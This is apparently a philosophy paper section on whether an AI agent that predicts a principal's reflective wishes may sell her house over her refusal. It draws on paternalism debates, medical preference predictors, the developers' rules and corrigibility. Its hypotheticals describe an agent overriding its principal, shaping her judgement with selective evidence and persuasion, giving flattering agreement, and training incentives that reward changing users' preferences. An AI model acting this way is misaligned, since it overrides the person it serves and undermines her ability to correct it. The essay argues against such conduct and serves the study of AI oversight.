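If Mara is contrary, she can't correctly believe any forecast the agent gives her. If she is suggestible, the agent can't cite the truth of "you will sell" as a reason to accept it, since "you will keep it" would have been just as true if she had believed that instead. If she is steady, MacKay's argument fails. Believing the forecast would change her brain but not what she does, so she would be wrong to reject it. Many habits and firm preferences are presumably steady in this sense.

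Even a steady Mara needn't treat a forecast of her decision as a reason for it. Knowing that she always gives in when her brother asks for a loan doesn't help her work out whether she should. But the agent's account isn't a forecast of her decision. "You would want to sell if you thought about it" does sound like a reason to sell, in the way that "you'd love this film" is a reason to see it. Velleman and MacKay show that Mara can make a decision that someone else has predicted, but not that she would be sensible to ignore good advice.

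### Wishes she has not formed

Some preferences don't exist until a person has to choose. An article in Fortune (2021) on the limits of AI in marketing gives the example of a shopper who has no clear idea how much extra she would pay for a slightly more attractive toaster until she is buying one. She constructs her preference from reviews and new options she comes across while shopping and couldn't have anticipated, so there is no preference for an algorithm to find beforehand.

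Mara's wish to sell also doesn't exist yet. That doesn't refute the agent's account, because the agent is supposed to know which wish she would form. A friend can know that she would love a film she has never heard of, though she doesn't love it now. But the agent is proposing to act in her name on a wish that nobody holds.

People often act on a forecast of what someone else will want, and it is usually welcome. Parents save for an education that a baby can't yet want. It would be absurd for Mara's agent to leave her without a train seat just because she had no preference between aisle and window. In these cases, the forecast stands in for a wish the person hasn't formed. But Mara has already formed a wish to keep the house and has said so. If the agent acted on its forecast instead, it would put a wish she might have one day ahead of one she has now.

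Putting a later wish ahead of a present one isn't always wrong either. Anyone who pays into a pension does it. Moran's argument helps to identify which wish is Mara's now, but it doesn't show why that wish should take priority. To show that, Mara needs an argument about who gets to trade one wish off against the other.

### The right to decide badly

Opponents of paternalism (interfering with someone for her own good) offer such an argument. They argue that some matters are a person's own to decide, and what Mara does with her house is plausibly one of them. They add that a matter isn't hers to decide if she may choose only what is best for her. So showing that Mara is choosing badly doesn't yet show that anyone else may choose for her.

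In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave two reasons for letting people run their own lives. The first is that an ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. That reason fails here because, by assumption, the agent knows them at least as well as she does. The second is that a person's own way of arranging her life is best because it is her own, not because it is best in itself. This reason doesn't depend on her knowing anything special, so the agent's ability to predict her doesn't weaken it.

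Someone who favours the sale can reply that it wouldn't be paternalism, because the agent is acting on Mara's wishes rather than its own idea of her good. One of Mill's examples seems to support this. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, an officer may seize him without really infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. Perhaps Mara, in the same sense, doesn't want to be left with a leaking house. But Mill thought that if the danger was uncertain, people should warn the man and then let him cross. The agent has had time to warn Mara, and she still objects to the sale after reading its reasons.

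Isaiah Berlin attacked the general form of the reply in "Two Concepts of Liberty" (1958). He called it a "monstrous impersonation" to equate what someone actually chooses with what he would choose if he were something he is not yet. Berlin was thinking of governments that coerce people in the name of their "real" selves. He accepted that there can be a case for coercing someone for his own good, but rejected the further claim that the person has therefore willed it and isn't being coerced. On this view, the agent may argue that selling would be good for Mara, but it can't claim to have her permission.

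If the agent respects Mara's refusal of a correct sale, she loses 10 points on the scores used earlier. If it honoured every mistaken refusal for forty years, she might end up much worse off by standards she would accept herself. Someone who cares only about how well her life goes will ask what she gets in return. Mill's answer is a life of her own making. People can reasonably disagree about how much that is worth, and the answer surely differs between a decision about a house and one about a fatal dose of something.

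### When it is better to follow an authority

Joseph Raz's theory of authority gives the agent a stronger case than the appeal to its principal's "real" wishes does. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argues that an authority is legitimate when it serves the people subject to it. His *normal justification thesis* says, roughly, that one party normally has authority over a second if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by accepting the first's directives as binding than by weighing those reasons herself. An arbitrator, for example, is supposed to decide on the merits of the dispute, and his ruling then replaces the two sides' own view of the merits instead of giving them one more consideration to weigh.

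Mara's agent appears to qualify. By assumption, her own reasons favour selling, and she would act on them better by following its recommendation. Her objection would then have no more force than a complaint from the side that lost the arbitration.

In "The Problem of Authority" (2006), Raz adds the proviso that the matter must be one where it is better to act on the right reasons than to decide for oneself. Mara loses nothing worth having if the agent decides which tax form to file. If it chose her husband, she might be happier than if she had chosen him herself, but she would lose something that a better match wouldn't replace. The house falls between the two, because it is an asset with a bad roof and what she does with it is also part of how she mourns her parents. The proviso protects her objection only if the house is more like a marriage than a tax form, and it gives no test for deciding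 that. Most people would accept the likeness to a marriage for a family home but not for a rental flat she has never visited.

Two further difficulties arise even if the house is more like a tax form. Raz holds that people must be able to find out who has authority over them, since they couldn't otherwise benefit from it. Mara can't easily tell an agent that is right from one that is confidently wrong, so this agent may lack authority over her even though it is right. Stephen Darwall, in "Authority and Reasons" (2010), objects that having good reason to follow someone's directives doesn't give that person the standing to demand obedience. An investor might do best by copying a brilliant financier's every trade, but the financier can't order her to, let alone trade her shares for her. Raz's theory may show that Mara ought to sell the house, but it takes a further argument to conclude that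 the agent may sell it for her.

### Wanting a say

Mara may also object because she wants the decision to be hers. T. M. Scanlon's lectures on *The Significance of Choice* (1986) help to separate the reasons she might have. A diner likes to choose from the menu partly because his choice is a good guide to what he will enjoy. That reason disappears if someone else can predict his enjoyment better, but two others remain. People want to choose the pictures on their own walls, even if an expert would choose better ones, because they want the result to express their own taste. They may also find it demeaning when others take over a choice that adults normally make for themselves.

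The agent can reply that a good account of what Mara would want already includes her wish to have a say. If she would mind being overruled, the agent can count that against selling. Suppose the sale is worth 10 points to her and being overruled takes away c points. Selling over her objection is then worth 10 − c, so if c is 4, the agent sells and she is 6 points better off.

This counts her wish without giving her a say. Her "no" stops the sale only if c is above 10, and the agent estimates c. She also gets to decide less often as the agent finds better deals. If c is 12, she can stop a sale worth 10 but not one worth 30. In the same way, a government that polled its citizens perfectly could count their fondness for voting and still cancel the election. Similarly, a man who wants to write a novel doesn't get what he wants if his agent writes an excellent one for him.

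Mara's wish to have a say has limits, as almost everyone's does. She doesn't want the agent to ask her about toothpaste, and she might gladly give up her say over the house if that would save her brother's life. She can set many of these limits herself, for example by telling the agent not to consult her about anything under $50. Where she hasn't, the agent has to guess. It doesn't have to guess about the house, because she has told it that she wants to decide.

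The agent might also discount Mara's wish to have a say, on the ground that she would stop caring about it if she reflected. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on why she wants a say. If she wants it only because she thinks she would choose better than the agent, she is by assumption wrong, and she may lose interest in deciding once the agent tells her so. But if she wants the choice to be hers even if she makes it badly, the agent has no false belief to correct.

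Even if the agent is right that a more reflective Mara would happily leave the house to it, that doesn't show that it may act, because the dispute is about whether it may act on her reflective wishes over her present refusal. People can give up their say, but they do so by agreeing to something. Ronald Dworkin remarked of political theories built on imaginary agreements that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. The same seems true of hypothetical permission. A defender of the agent could answer that Mara's present refusal has no special claim either, since it is only one of the things she would say under various conditions. But it is the only one she has actually said, and if that makes no difference, it is hard to see how she could ever give or refuse permission for anything.

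*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes training models whose only overriding goal is to keep their principal able to guide, correct and stop them. In one of its examples, the principal tells an agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, but the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. The paper counts this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than her control over it, even though many people would be pleased with the result. Such an agent, if trained as the paper proposes, would leave the house unsold without estimating c.

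An agent built this way would also carry out Mara's bad ideas. Potham and Harms count it as a failure if an agent refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and they suggest separate technical limits to block certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands. Their paper sets out a research programme and doesn't show that anyone can train such an agent. Supporters of the design also still need to explain why Mara deserves this control, using an argument such as Mill's or the practical one that the agent might be wrong after all.

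### Patients who cannot be asked

Medical ethicists have argued for over a decade about whether to act on predictions of what a person would want. When an adult loses the capacity to make decisions, a relative often has to decide by *substituted judgment*, choosing as the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) separates the factual question of what the patient would have decided in the circumstances from the moral claim that this is the right choice. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that those that exist often fail to cover what happens.

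Relatives are not very good at predicting what treatment a patient would want. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies in which patients said what they would choose in hypothetical situations and their relatives or other surrogates tried to predict the answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had picked them or had discussed treatment with them beforehand.

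Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of a patient's age, sex and background tend to want. Critics replied that even an accurate estimate would fail to respect the patient, because it wouldn't rest on her own values. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed a language model trained further on material by or about the individual, such as her emails, health records and answers to questionnaires.

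Georg Starke and Ralf Jox argued that respecting a patient's autonomy requires understanding the personal reasoning behind her preferences, which comes from knowing her and her story. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues reply in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) that it helps a family to know whether a grandfather would want treatment if he were in a coma with little chance of recovery, even if nobody knows why. A model could also identify evidence for people to assess, such as an old email in which a man says he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke.

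Another criticism is closer to Mara's case. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) reports the objection that these predictors reconstruct what a patient would probably prefer and don't express her will. However much of her data they use, their output isn't a preference that she has formed deliberately and authorised others to act on. Earp and colleagues defend the predictor mainly by comparing it with the alternatives. I think both points stand, because a good guess isn't consent but may be the best anyone can do for a patient who can no longer consent.

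So far the predictors have been barely more accurate than relatives. Earp and colleagues cite a prototype, built by a team that included Starke and Jox, that was up to 70.6% accurate. They also report that Biller-Andorno and colleagues think a predictor should clearly outperform relatives before anyone uses it to question their judgment. Using one to question the patient's own judgment would presumably require an even higher standard.

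Mara, unlike these patients, can speak. Substituted judgment is a rule for deciding on behalf of people who can't decide, and *Paediatric Preference Prediction* states that the usual principle for adults who can is to be guided by their wishes. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 forbids treating a person as unable to decide merely because she makes an unwise decision. The Act's test is whether she can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a decision, not whether she reaches the conclusion that a well-informed observer expected. So the agent can't use substituted judgment to justify deciding for Mara, however well it predicts what she would want.

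Surgical consent suggests why a principal's objection can matter even when it tells the agent nothing new. A surgeon may be certain that his patient will sign the consent form, but he still has to wait until she does, because her signature changes what he is allowed to do. A principal's refusal changes what the agent is allowed to do in the same way, even if the agent predicted it.

In the medical debate, Earp and colleagues say that even when a patient has lost the capacity to decide, doctors should ask about her present attitudes, as far as she can express them, both as clues to what she used to want and because they may deserve consideration in their own right.

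The medical evidence is also hard to use in support of Mara's agent. Researchers can't check a prediction with a patient who has lost capacity, and if she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. So they test predictors on competent people. They ask what treatment each person would want and count a prediction as correct if it matches the answer. A prediction of "sell" when Mara said "keep" would count as an error on such a test, so a high score wouldn't show that the predictor was entitled to contradict her.

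Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft a person's advance instructions while she can still correct and approve them, and Earp and colleagues welcome the suggestion. This seems the better model for Mara. The agent could draft a decision to sell, with its reasons, and the draft would have no effect unless she adopted it.

### What the developers' rules say

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules relevant to the dispute. OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company has reorganised the guidance around five values, including human agency, which concerns people's ability to make their own decisions, and faithfulness to human intent.

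The new text comes close to describing Mara's agent. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which OpenAI says it doesn't want a model that follows instructions only literally, but also warns against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". A model may consider how a user would respond if she had more time to think or knew facts she has overlooked. If she is about to send an angry email, it can tell her she might regret it. But it should not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. Under this rule, the agent could remind Mara about the roof and suggest that she sleep on the offer, but it couldn't accept the offer for her.

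Press reports describe several of the examples. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model that helps someone compare job offers may use priorities she has mentioned before, such as predictable hours, if it shows her these assumptions and lets her correct them. In Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a user who has asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse later asks for a chocolate fondant. The model should ask him once whether he means it, and place the order if he does. His present decision therefore overrides even a restriction he chose himself, and Mara never asked her agent to protect her from keeping the house. In another example, the model has to set out precise limits, a budget of at most $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the job, before it books a business trip to London. It must not exceed these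 limits even if doing so would serve the user's interests.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude uses the idea of what people would endorse on reflection more narrowly, to decide how much they should rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, in which case relying on Claude is acceptable. If she has said she wants to improve her own skills, it may not be. The constitution uses the idea here to limit Claude's influence over her, not to justify overruling her.

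Anthropic's rule that Claude should respect people's decisions about their own lives covers choices that may harm them, such as taking up a legal but very dangerous activity. Anthropic also holds Claude to a higher standard when it acts without instructions. In Anthropic's analogy, a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more to blame than one who does it on the client's instructions. An agent that sold Mara's house would be acting against her instructions, which is worse than acting without any.

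These rules don't all have the same basis. Anthropic wants people to be able to stop and correct Claude during the current period of development largely because training is imperfect and Claude's values may be flawed. That reason would no longer apply if everyone knew the agent was right. The rule about personal choices doesn't depend on possible error in the same way, since it covers decisions that really are bad for the person who makes them. In a March 2026 post on the earlier Model Spec, OpenAI similarly said it has models follow instructions that some people would disagree with because it values human autonomy and intellectual freedom.

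Both companies say their models don't yet fully behave as these documents describe; CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports this for OpenAI. Mowshowitz also complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have overdetermined answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases. The angry email is an easy case because the user loses almost nothing by pausing before he sends it. But Mara loses her buyer on Friday if the agent waits, and by assumption she would later wish it hadn't waited.

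## What makes contesting an account more than a formality

An agent that followed these rules would leave the house unsold and invite Mara to say what was wrong with its account. The invitation could help her a great deal if she caught a real mistake, but it would do nothing for her if the agent just thanked her for her objections, repeated its reasons and proposed the same sale the next month.

### Consent, explanation, complaint and veto

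For Mara to contest the agent's account, someone must examine her objection, and that examination must be able to change the result. She could have several other protections and still lack this one. If she signed an agreement in January letting the agent manage her property, her consent gives her no way to dispute what the agent does in June. If the agent explains why it thinks she would want to sell, she may understand the explanation fully and still have nowhere to send a reply. If she complains, someone receives the complaint, but nobody has to examine it. A veto would stop the sale without anyone examining whether she was right.

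Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a computer's refusal of a loan. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person or if she has explicitly consented, but it must then let her obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. So her consent doesn't cancel her right to contest, and hearing her view doesn't satisfy it. The drafters had in mind organisations that make decisions about people, and it is unclear whether the article would cover an agent that sells its own principal's house. The article also sets no standard of accuracy for the review, so an organisation would arguably comply even if its reviewer read every challenge carefully but couldn't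 tell good ones from bad ones.

### Four conditions

Contesting an account is more than a formality if it meets four conditions:

1. Mara can understand what the agent claims.
2. Her judgement of the claim is not the agent's product.
3. A sound objection is more likely to succeed than an unsound one.
4. When an objection succeeds, it changes what happens.

An objection is *sound* if the account is wrong. Even when the account is right, Mara may be entitled to refuse a sale because the house is hers, but she can do that without contesting the account. Small changes to her case show how each condition can fail.

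Suppose the agent backs its account with 4,000 of her messages and a numerical weight for each. It has hidden nothing, but Mara can't find the claim she would want to dispute. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar problem in a 2025 case about an automated credit check (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*). It held that giving someone a complex formula doesn't explain the decision, and suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Mara could use a statement such as "I would have said the opposite if you had repaired the roof last winter."

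She also needs to see the evidence for each claim. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that shows ChatGPT users what a model could infer about them from their own conversations, with links to the messages behind each inference. In their example, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note and mentions that she can still send a client some work that evening. The tool infers, with 78% confidence, that she may feel pressure to work while ill. Eighteen people judged 215 inferences about themselves. They were more often curious than distressed, though most found at least one inference that made them uncomfortable. Sometimes they thought the inference was wrong or distorted. At other times they accepted it as accurate but didn't want the system to have that information or anyone else to use it. Mara may likewise accept that the house is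 a burden but deny that this is a reason to sell it. She couldn't register that objection on a form that only let her mark the agent's statements as correct or incorrect.

In another version, the agent spends the week before the offer showing Mara repair bills and photographs of damp. By Monday she thinks of the house as a burden, and she agrees with the account when she reads it. She understands every claim and nobody has stopped her from objecting, but the agent has produced the judgement she was supposed to use to check its account.

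Or suppose the agent gives way to her objections whenever she sounds upset. It yields when she cries about the workshop, but not when she calmly points out that the survey describes the house next door. Her objections change what happens, but whether they succeed doesn't depend on whether the account is wrong.

Finally, suppose the agent accepts her point about the survey and corrects its account, but has already signed the contract. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?*, argue that people need to be able to reshape a system's account of them as well as see it. Their system, Tempo, infers a person's long-term goals from screenshots of her computer. Fourteen people used it for a week and mostly rated the goals it inferred for them as accurate. Tempo might conclude, for example, that a user is trying to move to a cheaper city. If she changes this to building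 a stable home for a growing family, Tempo treats her edit as a constraint on what it infers later, so the correction affects more than the sentence she changed. But an edit takes effect whether or not it is true, which makes it closer to a veto over Tempo's description of her than a test of it.

### A score for telling sound objections from unsound ones

The third condition has a natural measure:

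D = P(objection succeeds | it is sound) − P(objection succeeds | it is unsound)

If a procedure upholds 90% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones, D is 0.7. A perfect procedure scores 1, and one that upholds objections at random scores 0. (Medical statisticians use the same difference, known as Youden's index, to judge how well a test separates the sick from the healthy.)

An unconditional veto also scores 0, because every objection succeeds and D = 1 − 1. An agent that ignores all objections gets the same score, 0 − 0, but Mara is far better off with the veto because it fully meets the condition that success must change what happens. The score measures only what a procedure adds by examining an objection, and a veto involves no examination.

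A veto can still prevent mistakes, because Mara is more likely to object to a wrong sale than a right one. On the figures used earlier, she objects to 80% of wrong sales and 30% of right ones, and a veto blocks every sale she objects to. If her objections go to a hearing with a score of 0.7 instead, it blocks 72% of the wrong sales and only 6% of the right ones. With a right sale worth 10 points and a wrong one −100, the hearing does better if the agent's accounts are right more than about 77% of the time, and otherwise the veto does. Someone who distrusts the agent therefore has good reason to prefer the veto, even when a fairly good hearing is available.

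An agent that agrees with whatever its principal says would score 0 as well, and it could do more harm than an honest veto. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on posts by people whom an online community had judged to be in the wrong in a personal dispute. In 51% of cases, the models told the writers that they were not at fault. In a further experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with an AI. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they had been right, less willing to make amends, and more trusting of the AI. Developers have since replaced these models, but the effect on people doesn't depend on which model flatters them. Mara knows that nobody checks her reasons when she uses a veto, but she may think they have been checked if an agreeable agent tells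 her that she has made an excellent point about the workshop.

Calculating D requires knowing which objections were sound. For claims about roofs and prices, a tester could put known errors into some accounts and check whether objections to them succeed more often than objections to correct accounts. This test isn't possible for Mara's reflective wishes, because there is no agreed answer to compare the account with. A good score on surveys and tax bills would be some evidence that the procedure works, but the agent could still win every argument about what the house means to her.

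### When the agent has shaped the judgement that checks it

Asking people to help build their own agents looks like a good way to meet all four conditions, because each person can read the agent's description of them, correct it and watch the corrections take effect. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, tried this with 12 people in the UK, who each worked on an agent that would represent them in decisions about home energy. A language model drafted a description of each person from a survey. In an interview of about an hour, each person revised the description, answered three test questions and compared their answers with the agent's. The description was then updated where the answers clearly differed.

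In a later survey, Fell put new scenarios separately to the participants and their agents. Without seeing their agents' answers, 10 of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well. But some agents took the same side as their owners every time, and others hardly ever did. Participants sometimes chose "neither", while the agents never did and took strong positions more often. On a proposal to slow down car charging when little renewable power was available, every agent that took the opposite side from its owner was in favour. The owners worried about needing the car in a hurry, while the agents cited the electricity grid. This pattern appeared only when Fell compared all the agents with their owners, so no participant could have noticed it.

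Some participants also adopted their agent's view. One man who had opposed automatic control of his appliances read the agent's answer and realised that he minded only control by somebody else. That may have been a real discovery. Another participant had supported a condition on cheap tariffs because it would discourage people from sitting and watching television all day. The agent instead stressed how hard such households might find it to change their habits, and the participant said it had cleverly captured "everything that I would want". This seems less like a discovery, because the agent had replaced a harsh opinion with a kinder one that most people would rather hold.

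Fell calls the process an "overtrust engine". People had helped make the agents, saw mostly successful tests, and tended to recognise themselves in general statements that would fit almost anyone. With only twelve participants, the study can't show how common any of this is, and all the agents ran on one model. Fell also points out that the later survey isn't a stable standard for judging the agents. Few people have settled views on energy tariffs, so someone who disagrees with her agent in the survey may have changed her mind. But this doesn't make the participants' confidence any better as evidence. An agent and its principal can come to agree because the agent has learned about her, because she has moved towards the agent's view, or both, and she could feel strongly understood in any of these cases.

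A person may even decide differently because she believes a machine has predicted her choice, without hearing the prediction. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, ran four studies with 1,305 people, based on a puzzle called Newcomb's problem. Box A held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only box B, and nothing if it had predicted that she would take both. The contents were already fixed when she chose, so taking both always earned a dollar more. In the second study, about 15% of people left the dollar behind when a random device had filled box B, compared with 42% to 45% when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, though no predicting system existed.

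Taking only box B and leaving the dollar can be reasonable for someone who treats her own choice as a sign of what the AI predicted, provided she thinks the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. But people in the AI groups estimated its accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar gave estimates no higher than those who took it. In a later study, participants played five rounds against an AI that always made the same prediction, and its accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because they changed their behaviour. Human experts had a somewhat larger effect than AI in a set of imagined scenarios, so the effect isn't limited to AI.

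The stakes in these studies were a few dollars, and the payoffs depended on the prediction, whereas Mara's wouldn't. But her agent has a real record of forecasting her. If it tells her on Monday that she will be less sure by Thursday, she may look for signs of doubt in herself and find some. The forecast then comes true, the agent's record improves, and she has more reason to believe the next forecast.

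The agent can also argue for its account. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had helped to choose the topics and prepared for about eight hours, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated. The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Debaters who then practised against the AI that had beaten them didn't improve significantly.

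The AI seems to have won by saying more. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to about 50 words per message and a human typing speed, it made about 12 claims, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. People's sense that their partner had made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how much of what they heard was inaccurate.

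These were conversations with strangers about public policy, and the AI had instructions to persuade. Its advantage over human persuaders was somewhat smaller with better-informed people, and Mara knows more about her house than most people know about policy. But her agent also knows which arguments have moved her before. The result suggests an easy precaution. Mara could have the agent make its case in short messages, at a pace that leaves her time to think of a reply, though this wouldn't make its claims any more accurate.

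An agent could influence Mara in these ways without anyone intending it, if its training rewards the result. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model a person whose preferences, written θ, can change at each step. A system might add up how the person rates each step at the time it happens:

U = R(step 1, judged by θ₁) + R(step 2, judged by θ₂) + …

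In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would currently rate this at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would rate each further showing at +100. The ratings over three steps add up to +100, so the system gets its highest total by converting him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommendation systems trained to maximise engagement over time have much the same incentive.

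Judging every step by Bob's original preferences, θ₀, removes that incentive but creates another. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first interacts with him, it will try to keep him one. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences should count. Each either rewards influence that people may not want or is so cautious that the system should do nothing in many situations.

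If a developer trained agents on how content people are with their decisions a year later, Mara's agent could score well by predicting her better or by changing her until she fitted its predictions. She would object less often in either case, so a drop in the share of accounts that users dispute, say from 10% to 2%, would not show that the accounts had improved.

Requiring that the agent has had no influence on Mara would be too strict. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence that people form many preferences while acting and answering questions, so asking someone what she wants can change what she wants. People may rank options differently depending on whether they have to choose between them or put a price on them. They also tend to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no firm preference before. If the agent sold the house and Mara was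 relieved six months later, the sale might have caused the preference that seemed to justify it.

A more workable test is whether the agent could have talked her into the opposite view just as easily. Photographs of damp would fail, because photographs of the workshop in June would have moved her the other way. An honest survey of the roof would do better, because a rotten roof is rotten whichever true facts the agent selects. Researchers could run this test on many people facing similar decisions, giving half of them an agent that argues for selling and half one that argues for keeping. If nearly everyone chose what their agent had argued for, their agreement would be almost no evidence of what they wanted. Their objections could fail the same test, since an agent can also provoke people into refusing.

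### A voice that changes nothing

People can find a procedure fairer when they get to speak, even if what they say can't change the decision. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Lind, Kanfer and Earley gave 179 students a task with a performance goal. Some could give their opinion before the experimenter set the goal, some only afterwards, when it was too late to change it, and some not at all. The students who spoke beforehand judged the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still thought it fairer than those who never spoke. A feeling of control over the goal explained only part of the difference.

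This finding is partly a reason to let people speak. Being heard is a sign of respect, and someone who has lost her parents' house may well want to tell the agent what it meant to her even if nothing can bring it back. But I think the finding is mainly a warning about how to judge whether contestation is real. A company that asked its users whether their hearing had been fair could get good marks for hearings that never changed a decision, and it would have a reason to prefer such hearings because listening costs less than reversing a sale. It is decent to let Mara speak when she can't change the outcome, as long as she knows that. If she thinks she can change it, the hearing may only make her easier to overrule.

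### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky considered the opposite kind of safeguard, one with great power and no discussion. Before an AI acted irrevocably on humanity's extrapolated wishes, someone chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. This *Last Judge* could refuse the outcome but not amend it. As Yudkowsky put it, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." A judge who could adjust the outcome would replace everyone else's wishes with his own. Even repeated refusals steer a little. Picking one of three outcomes exerts log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence, and Yudkowsky would be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen outcomes in search of a good one.

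Yudkowsky also guesses that an AI would harm people by arguing with them about their extrapolated wishes, or even by showing them its reasoning, because they ought to work out their own philosophies. He thinks it silly and dangerous for people to argue with their own extrapolated volition, since they would be inventing objections to a good answer. Yet he says he would have no obligation to change his opinions to match humanity's extrapolated wishes, because he needs to make his own decisions to grow up. The persuasion experiments give some support to his worry that an AI's reasons would threaten people's independence more than they would help their understanding. But a judge who doesn't see the AI's reasons can only go by how the outcome looks to him.

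A judge might reject a good outcome because it looked bad. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and points out that an American from 1800 would be horrified by much of America in 2000, including things that are plainly better. A judge might also accept a terrible outcome because it looked pleasant. *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* argues that even with such a judge, it would be just as urgent to work out what an AI should aim at, since nobody can yet reliably tell a good aim from a disastrous one.

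The reason for not letting the Last Judge steer mostly doesn't apply to Mara. The Last Judge must not steer because the future belongs to other people too, but the house and the wishes in the account are supposed to be hers. She takes nothing from anyone if she changes "sell" to "sell to someone who will keep the workshop". If she could only answer yes or no, she couldn't make that correction, which is the most useful thing she has to say.

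It would also leave her exposed to an agent that keeps asking. On the earlier figures, she lets through 20% of wrong sales. If the agent proposed the same wrong sale five times and her answers were independent, the chance of her accepting at least once would be 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A veto therefore needs a rule that the agent may not ask again unless something has changed.

### What each form costs as the gap widens

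Mara could contest the sale by argument, veto it, ask for time to reconsider, or give the agent no control over the house. The table compares these options on the scores used earlier, for an agent whose accounts are right 95% of the time. The rates at which a hearing upholds objections and the rates for the nights of persuasion are invented.

| Form | D | Right sales blocked | Wrong sales that go ahead | Average value |
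|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument, small gap (upholds 90% of sound objections, 20% of unsound ones) | 0.7 | 6% | 28% | 7.53 |
| Argument, wide gap (upholds 30% and 5%) | 0.25 | 1.5% | 76% | 5.56 |
| Veto, used at once | 0 | 30% | 20% | 5.65 |
| Veto, after three quiet nights | 0 | 2% | 40% | 7.31 |
| Veto, after three nights of persuasion | 0 | 2% | 90% | 4.81 |
| Reserved matter, where Mara never starts a sale | – | 100% | 0% | 0 |

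Argument does the least harm when the agent is right, because most unsound objections fail and Mara loses little more than an evening. A confident agent will therefore favour argument even when it is wrong. As the gap in capability widens, more of her sound objections fail because she can't put them well enough or can't answer the reply. If the agent decides who has won, it will already have rejected any objection that it forecast and explained away. A second system arguing her side, as in debate, might slow the rise in the number of sound objections that fail.

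A veto works equally well however wide the gap becomes, as long as the agent hasn't shaped the judgement behind it. When the agent is right, she loses every good sale she vetoes. At the rates in the table, she loses an average of 3 points per correct account with a veto, compared with 0.6 with argument when the gap is small.

Mara loses almost nothing by waiting from Monday to Thursday, since the buyer will wait until Friday. If he wanted an answer within the hour, she would lose the sale by waiting. The figures for three quiet nights come from the earlier example, in which she drops nearly all her mistaken objections and keeps most of the sound ones. If the agent spends those nights trying to persuade her, she drops the sound ones too, and she would have done better to refuse on Monday and stop listening. A waiting period protects her only if the agent says nothing during it except to answer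 her questions.

Some evidence suggests that persuasion fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had almost disappeared too, so fading doesn't show that an argument was bad. Nobody measured the effect after three days, which is all the time Mara has. In a related experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, and human canvassers raised them by about 7. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they detected no effect on what people gave, but the first donations had already gone to charity. Waiting for an argument's effect to fade helps Mara only if she hasn't yet acted on it, so delay is most valuable before a step she can't undo.

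Reserving a matter means that the agent takes no step in it unless Mara starts one. Of all the forms, this one loses her the most when the agent is right, because she misses every good sale she would never have thought of. She could miss fewer by letting the agent advise her about the house, but that would again expose her to its persuasion. Reserving the house does settle who decides, however skilled the agent is at argument or prediction.

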